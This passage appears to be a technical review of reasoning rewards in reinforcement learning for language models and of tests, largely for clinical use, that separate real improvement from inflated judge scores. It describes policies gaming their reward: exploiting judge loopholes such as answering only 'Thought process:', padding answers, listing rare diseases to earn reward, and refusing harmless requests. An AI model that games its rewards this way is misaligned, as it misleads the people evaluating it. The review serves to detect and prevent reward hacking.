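These results don't rule out a useful reward for reasoning in general writing. When several answers to a prompt are about equally good, a score for the final answer provides little information about which way of thinking to reinforce. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, tried to supply that information with a checklist for each prompt.

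GPT-4o read a preferred and a rejected answer to the prompt and listed about five things the preferred one had usually taken into account, such as the user's underlying intent or the risks of some advice. During training, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored the reasoning trace on each item from 2 to 10. If s is the average, the checklist score is (s − 6) / 4, with a minimum of 0, so reasoning that is only adequate scores 0.

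Good reasoning often accompanies good answers, so adding this score directly would partly reward the same thing twice. The researchers therefore subtracted the part that the answer's own score predicted:

$$\text{surplus} = \max(0,\ \text{checklist score} - \alpha \times \text{answer score})$$

Here α is a running average of the ratio between the two scores. If the reasoning averages 8, the checklist score is 0.5. With an answer score of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, the surplus is 0.2. Weighted by 0.05, it adds 0.01 to the total reward. One extra point from the reward model that scores the answer adds about the same amount, because the researchers rescaled its raw scores from a 95-point range. The surplus can change which of two similarly good answers gets the higher reward, but it can't make up for a much worse answer.

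They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train five models with and without the surplus. GPT-4.1 compared the final answers on three sets of prompts. The net preference in the table is the share of comparisons that the model trained with the surplus won, minus the share it lost. The last three columns show length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which GPT-4.1 also judged.

| Model | Net preference (points) | 95% interval, all prompts pooled | Win rate, no reasoning reward (%) | Win rate, checklist score added directly (%) | Win rate, surplus added (%) |
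|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.58 | 0.21 to 16.04 | 12.74 | 11.47 | 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.92 | 1.88 to 17.54 | 24.05 | 24.49 | 25.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.25 | 0.62 to 16.67 | 11.13 | 12.67 | 13.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.67 | −0.63 to 15.00 | 16.85 | 16.20 | 16.87 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7.75 | −1.46 to 14.61 | 4.28 | 4.85 | 5.96 |

GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of all five models trained with the surplus, but for two the interval includes zero. On AlpacaEval, the gain ranged from almost zero for Llama-3.1-8B to about 2 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Directly adding the checklist score lowered the win rate for two models, so the result depended on how the reasoning reward entered the total.

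On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt-specific checklist also led to better answers on all three sets than either a single checklist for all prompts or a generic reward, in which the judge rated the whole trace for qualities such as coherence and relevance. A generic rating is the easiest reasoning reward for a policy to satisfy with well-organised text, whereas a checklist item about a user's constraints requires the trace to address them.

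Liu and colleagues checked the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of 80 prompts, and Gemini also preferred the models trained with the surplus in all five cases. Neither Gemini nor GPT-4.1 had supplied the reward. Qwen2.5-7B's total output grew during training, but its final answers on AlpacaEval stayed about the same length, so padding in the answers probably doesn't explain its gains there.

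This is reasonable evidence that language models prefer the new answers. The researchers report no human ratings and no test of factual accuracy, so they have not independently confirmed that the answers are more useful or more often true. In one of their examples, about challenges in education, the main visible change is that the new answer covers more topics. Judges of medical answers also rewarded broader coverage, sometimes while accuracy fell.

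*R2-Write* (2026) rewards a narrower part of the reasoning in open-ended writing, the passages where a model criticises and revises its draft. It scores these passages on whether the problem the model identified was real, whether the proposed change fits the rubric, and whether the final text includes that change. The reward improved these scores and shortened the reasoning traces by 20%, while the writing kept its gains from ordinary reinforcement learning. Checking for the change in the final text ties the reasoning to what the reader sees, but a policy could still introduce an easy mistake in order to correct it.

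## Tests that separate real improvement from a higher score

When a reasoning score rises and measured accuracy doesn't, finding out why takes more than one test. Comparing accuracy on enough cases can rule out an undetected gain. Judges not used in training and checks on text length can reveal that the model has exploited the scorer, and blinded clinicians can judge whether the new text is useful.

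### Ruling out a missed gain in accuracy

A team should first run the old and new models on the same cases and count those that only one model gets right. Suppose there are 500 cases, of which 32 are right only with the new model and 28 only with the old one. Accuracy has risen by 4 / 500, or 0.8 points. The standard error depends on these 60 disagreements:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{32 + 28 - (32 - 28)^2/500}}{500} \approx 1.55 \text{ points}$$

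The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2.2 to +3.8 points. The data are compatible with both a gain of 3 points and a loss of 2, so the team can't report that accuracy stayed the same.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation because the same questions are usually hard for both models. If each model answered about 70% of the questions correctly and the team treated their results as separate samples, the interval would be almost twice as wide.

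The McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 32 to 28 would be if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model. The exact p-value here is about 0.70. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which is less conservative in small samples and gives 0.61. Neither value is evidence that the models are equally accurate, because, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains, a real difference also produces a high p-value when there are too few cases to detect it.

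To support a claim of no meaningful change, a team needs an *equivalence test*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure, which starts by setting a margin based on the smallest difference that would matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and another checks whether they rule out a gain that large. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points and expresses the tests as intervals:

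- The models are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and +2.
- The new model is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by as much as the margin, if the 95% interval lies entirely above −2.

In the example, the 90% interval runs from −1.7 to +3.3, so the result doesn't show equivalence. It doesn't show non-inferiority either, because the 95% interval reaches −2.2. With a margin of 3 points, the new model would be non-inferior but still not equivalent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) is stricter and requires the 95% interval for equivalence too. Both papers require teams to set the margin before anyone sees the data, since a team could otherwise pick 4 points afterwards and declare the models equivalent.

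Establishing that two models are equivalent takes many cases. If two equally accurate models disagree on 12% of cases, as in the example, a team needs about 2,600 cases for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is equivalent within 2 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but that certifying equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

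In the same paper, small net differences in accuracy hid larger changes. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items on which the two models differed was about five times the median difference in accuracy. A clinical team should therefore read the cases that changed, because the 28 that only the old model got right may be more serious than the 32 that only the new one got right.

The interval accounts for chance in which cases were selected, but not for differences between training runs or errors in the reference. If 10% of the reference labels for a yes-or-no finding are wrong at random, a true gain of 3 points appears on average as 2.4. Several images from one patient also carry less information than the same number from different patients, so the formula makes the interval too narrow when a test set contains many images from the same patients.

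### Counting rare findings separately

Two models can be equivalent in overall accuracy even when one is dangerously worse at detecting a rare finding. Suppose 10 of the 500 cases have a collapsed lung. If the old model finds eight of them and the new model finds two, overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, but the share detected falls from 80% to 20%.

Ten cases are also too few to show that a model is safe. Even if it finds all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 cases without a miss, so a team may need to collect extra examples of the findings it most wants the model not to miss.

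A test also needs to count false alarms. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a policy that added rare diseases to every case because they sometimes earned reward. That policy would have scored well on a count of rare diseases found. It also gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. To catch these, the researchers compared each diagnosis with the alternatives that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case, and treated it as uninformative if it matched most of them too. A team can run the same check on a test set.

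### Removing one reward at a time

If accuracy really has changed little, the team next needs to find out what raised the reasoning score. It trains the same starting model twice on the same data, once with the full reward and once without the reasoning term. If outside readers rate both models' reasoning equally highly, the reasoning term did not cause the improvement they see. If their ratings improve only with the full reward, the reasoning term probably caused the improvement, though the readers could share the scorer's biases.

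One run of each version is rarely enough to show a real improvement. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on science questions. When they had the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, the average score on one test rose from 0.371 to 0.400. But the standard deviation across repeated runs with ratings was 0.071, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite.

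GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so removing a term also changes the influence of the remaining terms. Another run can control for this by shuffling the reasoning scores among the samples in each group. The scores keep the same spread, but each sample's score no longer depends on its text.

### Plotting both scores over training

Comparing only the first and last models can miss a gain that training later reversed. The team should score answers to the same held-out prompts at regular checkpoints, using both the training judge and an outside judge, and record accuracy and length. The model is probably exploiting the training judge if that judge's scores keep rising after the outside judge's scores have started to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and self-internalization gap can help locate the turning point.

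A flat score from an outside judge is harder to interpret than a falling one, because the judge may already be scoring near the top of its scale. Using that judge to choose the best checkpoint also inflates its score in the final report, so a cautious team would report results from a different judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the value of a warning signal depends on whether developers train on it, filter outputs with it or use it only for analysis afterwards.

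The same problem can affect attempts to improve a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's instructions on 10 cases, and the judge came to fit those cases rather than human judgment in general. In a separate campaign with 54 expert-labelled code repositories, rewriting the rubric achieved little, but having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 points, to 51.85%. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the verdict before the critique usually trained better policies. The best order seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a team has to test it on its own material.

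### How closely medical judges agree with experts

An outside judge is useful only if its scores agree with experts' ratings. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with seven physicians who had rated summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. On 40 test summaries, the best judge, GPT-o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' median scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each of its evaluations took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician needed about 10 minutes.

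The form of correlation used measures consistency, so a judge that scored every summary one point too high could still get a perfect correlation of 1. GPT-o3-mini tended to give the same score as the physicians or one point higher. Constant leniency doesn't affect a comparison of two models because it raises both scores equally. But if the judge is lenient towards a feature that training has made more common, that leniency raises the trained model's score more.

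Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested judges on reports covering several types of scan and parts of the body. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the order in which a judge and an expert rank pairs of reports. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

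Among ten models given instructions but no examples, Claude Opus 4.6 did best on one of two datasets, with a tau of 0.463, which corresponds to ordering about 73% of pairs as the experts did. Adding 10 rated reports to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's tau from 0.445 to 0.490. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the same dataset reached 0.578 there but only 0.185 on the other dataset. A judge that does well on one hospital's reports may therefore do poorly on another's.

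The judges also missed some kinds of error more than others. When the researchers planted errors in reports, every judge found most of the false findings but undercounted omissions when there was more than one. If training made reports shorter, as it did for Gundersen and colleagues, the judges would therefore miss some of the missing findings. They also agreed less with radiologists on the number of rarer errors, such as wrong severity (0.26 to 0.47), than on the number of false and missing findings (0.52 to 0.59).

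Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed on 93.1% of them. Agreement can also vary between criteria for the same answers. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* used kappa, which corrects for chance, to measure agreement between a judge and a senior ophthalmologist. Kappa was 0.79 for accuracy but 0.44 for completeness, which many rubrics reward heavily. Between two ophthalmologists, it was 0.66 for accuracy and 0.57 for completeness, so the judge fell short of human agreement only on completeness.

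Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined the effect of a hospital replacing its experts with a language model judge. They tested six openly available models on German clinical texts and used one of the best-aligned judges for each task. The replacement changed 57.2% of ratings and 41.7% of winners in paired comparisons. In a separate test, the judge missed 10% of the errors that an expert had marked as major or critical.

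These results conflict less with Croxford and colleagues' than they seem to. Pakull and colleagues also found high reliability on many rating criteria, but their coefficient gives a judge about 94% of the credit for a rating that is one point off on a five-point scale. A judge can therefore have high reliability even if its ratings differ from the experts' more than half the time.

On summaries of medical reports, the judge rated accuracy too high far more often than too low, and it rated conciseness too high on nearly every summary. Experts preferred discharge summaries written by people in 84.6% of comparisons, while the judge preferred them in 66.3%. Combining several models in a jury gave no clear benefit. A judge that is lenient about accuracy and length, and favors model-written text more than experts do, would be a poor check on a policy that has learned to write long, fluent and wrong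 answers.

### Why agreement before training may not last

Researchers usually measure a judge's agreement with experts on texts that nobody has optimised against the judge. Suppose a judge agrees with experts on 95% of ordinary answers but only 20% of answers that end with a confident summary. If 2% of answers end that way before training, overall agreement is 93.5%. If training raises that share to 60%, agreement falls to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed.

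A judge that agrees less often with reference labels on fixed texts doesn't always produce a worse policy either. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 10 matched their reference labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. Yet the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they produced fewer ties for GRPO. Several of these differences were small, and a larger model from the judge's own family graded the policies.

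The remedy is to check the outside judge again on outputs from late in training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 versus 0.807), but it rated some responses as less harmful, on average, than they did. They therefore used it to measure changes in harmfulness during training, not absolute levels.

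Even judges from different families can share a weakness. Liu and colleagues trained policies that earned high marks from such judges for refusing harmless requests, and they suggest using several judges and prompts and updating them during development. The input format also needs to stay the same, because changing a checklist's format can change which judge's scores show the larger gain.

### Comparing answers of similar length

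Length needs a separate check because judge models from many model families give higher scores to longer answers. The simplest method is to group prompts by how much longer the new model's answer is than the old model's. The figures in this table are invented.

| Length of new answer compared with old | Prompts | Average gain in judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 80 | 0.1 |
| 10% to 50% longer | 120 | 0.5 |
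| More than 50% longer | 200 | 0.9 |
| All prompts | 400 | 0.62 |

Most of the gain comes from prompts where the new answer is much longer. The judge may be rewarding padding, or the longer answers may contain information that patients need. To distinguish the two, the team can pad the old model's answers with restatements and have the judge score them again. If the scores rise, the judge rewards length itself. If they don't, the team should look at what the new answers added.

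The groups can mislead because they contain different prompts. Answers may stay short mainly on easy questions, where neither model has much room to improve. Cutting every answer to the same length is worse because it may remove a conclusion or a safety warning. Having both models write within the same word limit is better, although it doesn't test how they normally write.

### Asking clinicians who don't know which model wrote the text

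None of these checks can show that a change helps the people who read the text. To test that, clinicians need to compare outputs from both models on the same cases, in random order and with identical formatting. They should see the image or patient record, and they should list specific errors before giving an overall preference, because fluent writing can influence doctors too. If the claimed benefit is that reports are easier to check, the study should measure how many wrong reports reviewers catch and how long the review takes.

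Such studies are expensive. Two physicians who each rate both models' summaries for 200 patients need about 133 hours between them, at 10 minutes per evaluation. An LLM judge could rate the same 400 summaries for about $20 at Croxford and colleagues' price. Small studies also give imprecise results. If clinicians prefer the new model in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

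Blinded clinicians can also check the judge for bias. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician who didn't know where the answers came from agreed with a language-model evaluator on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses. For 37 patients, the physician also looked for signs that the evaluator favoured diagnoses from AI or from people and found none, but the researchers caution that there were too few disagreements to reveal much.

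Blinding fails if the trained model has a recognisable style, such as the same opening phrase in every reply. When clinicians disagree about what makes a good answer, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, an average of their preferences may not represent any of them.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A reasoning trace can be clear and correct but have little to do with how the model reached its answer, which weakens any claim that better reasoning shows doctors why the model chose a diagnosis. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this with two scores in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

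*Causal importance of reasoning*, or CIR, measures how much the model's answer changes as the trace unfolds. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its final answer at that point, pₖ, with the probability after the full trace of T tokens:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.25 until the final step and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.29 with natural logarithms.

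*Sufficiency of reasoning*, or SR, measures whether the trace makes sense by itself. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. SR is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass even if it skips necessary steps.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

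To test whether the model needed to reason, the researchers trained it again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did slightly better than the one that reasoned, by 0.053 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where either measure was high, the version that reasoned did better by 0.18.

Two remedies raised both CIR and SR. On eight tasks with low scores, the researchers trained the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 rather than about 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 rather than below 0.1. The second remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which kept accuracy about the same. Because a policy could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and SR still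 improved.

These were not medical tasks, and CIR can mislead in two ways. Cutting a trace short creates an unusual input, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the missing steps. A high score also doesn't mean the reasoning is right, since a false statement can determine the answer. A medical team could add a simpler test by changing one decisive finding in the trace, such as "effusion" to "no effusion", and checking whether the diagnosis changes to match.

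### Testing whether the answer depends on the image

The same idea applies to the image when a model reads scans. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on 400 medical questions. One version had no medical training. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, one on text questions and the other on questions with images. Each version answered every question three times, with the correct image, a blank grey image, and a random image from the same test.

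*Image sensitivity* is the share of answers that change when a random image replaces the correct one.

| Model | Accuracy with correct image (%) | Loss of accuracy with blank image (points) | Loss of accuracy with random image (points) | Image sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 48.2 |
| Trained on text | 56.2 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 50.0 |
| Trained on images | 58.8 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 39.8 |

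Training on images raised accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered image sensitivity by 8.4 points. The evidence for the fall in sensitivity is stronger. If we treat the models' results as separate samples, the 95% interval for that fall is roughly 1.5 to 15 points, while the interval for the accuracy gain easily includes zero.

Zafar and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the image-trained model's answers ignored the image, but the test can't establish this. If the question is whether the liver is normal and both scans show a normal liver, a model that examines each scan carefully will give the same answer twice. The fall on the same questions still suggests that the model came to rely less on the image. Pairs of images with different correct answers, like those Vosoughi and colleagues used, avoid this ambiguity.

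The measures can also conflict. On one of the four question sets, image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29% while the loss of accuracy with a random image grew from 9 to 17 points. The model changed its answers less often, but more of the changes were from right to wrong. With only 100 questions in each set, chance could explain part of this.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* includes an example in which a chest X-ray replaced the abdominal scan for a question about the liver. The text-trained model's reasoning included the point that a chest X-ray isn't suited to assessing the liver, but its answer was that the liver was normal. The image-trained model declined to answer, yet it had the lowest overall image sensitivity of the three, so a few striking examples are a poor substitute for the full test.

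### Predicting exploits before training

A team can also look for likely exploits before it pays for a training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* proposes a measure called *exposure*, the number of times per training step that a policy can expect to earn reward from a given trick:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

A trick's exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of samples per step, p is how often the untrained policy uses the trick, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 samples per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A trick that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first trick sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

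The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 tricks, such as answering only "Thought process:". The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick could be identified from the judge's error rate alone in 6 runs, and from the policy's habits alone in 2. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 became established in these runs.

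All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When most honest answers in a group fail, an accepted trick may be the only sample that earns a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. On average, this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Clinical teams that train on difficult cases to get more informative groups may therefore make exploitation more likely.

The prediction has limits. The untrained policy almost never used these tricks (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers had to add them to its fine-tuning data. They made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, but exposure also predicted the first exploit in six further runs where their share was 3% to 3.8%. Exposure doesn't predict later exploits, and in several runs a trick that the judge accepted more often replaced the first. Like tests with planted biases, the prediction also works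 only for tricks that somebody has thought to list.

### A minimal protocol in order of cost

1. Before training, write down the target, the margin for accuracy, and the rare findings that need their own counts. Set aside test cases that nobody will use to choose prompts, weights or checkpoints.
2. List tricks that might fool the judge, measure how often it accepts them, and count how often the starting policy uses them. A few thousand samples were enough in the mathematics experiments, about 5% of what one training run generates. Fix the judge's instructions if a common trick earns reward.
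3. Save the answers from every checkpoint. Plot the reward, accuracy and length, and calculate the paired interval for accuracy. If it still includes a gain larger than the margin, add cases before concluding that accuracy is unchanged.
4. Have a judge from another model family score the first, middle and last checkpoints, and compare answers of similar length. If only the training judge reports a gain, read the answers with the highest rewards before going further.
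5. Swap the images and cut or alter the reasoning traces. This takes no new training, only extra answers from models the team already has.
6. Ask at least two blinded clinicians to compare 100 to 200 pairs of outputs. Choose half of the cases at random to estimate how often the new model is better, and half where the judges disagree most to find out which judge is right.
7. Train again without the reasoning reward, with at least three runs of each version. For a large model this may cost more than all the other steps together, so it makes sense only if the clinicians found an improvement that the team wants to attribute to that reward.
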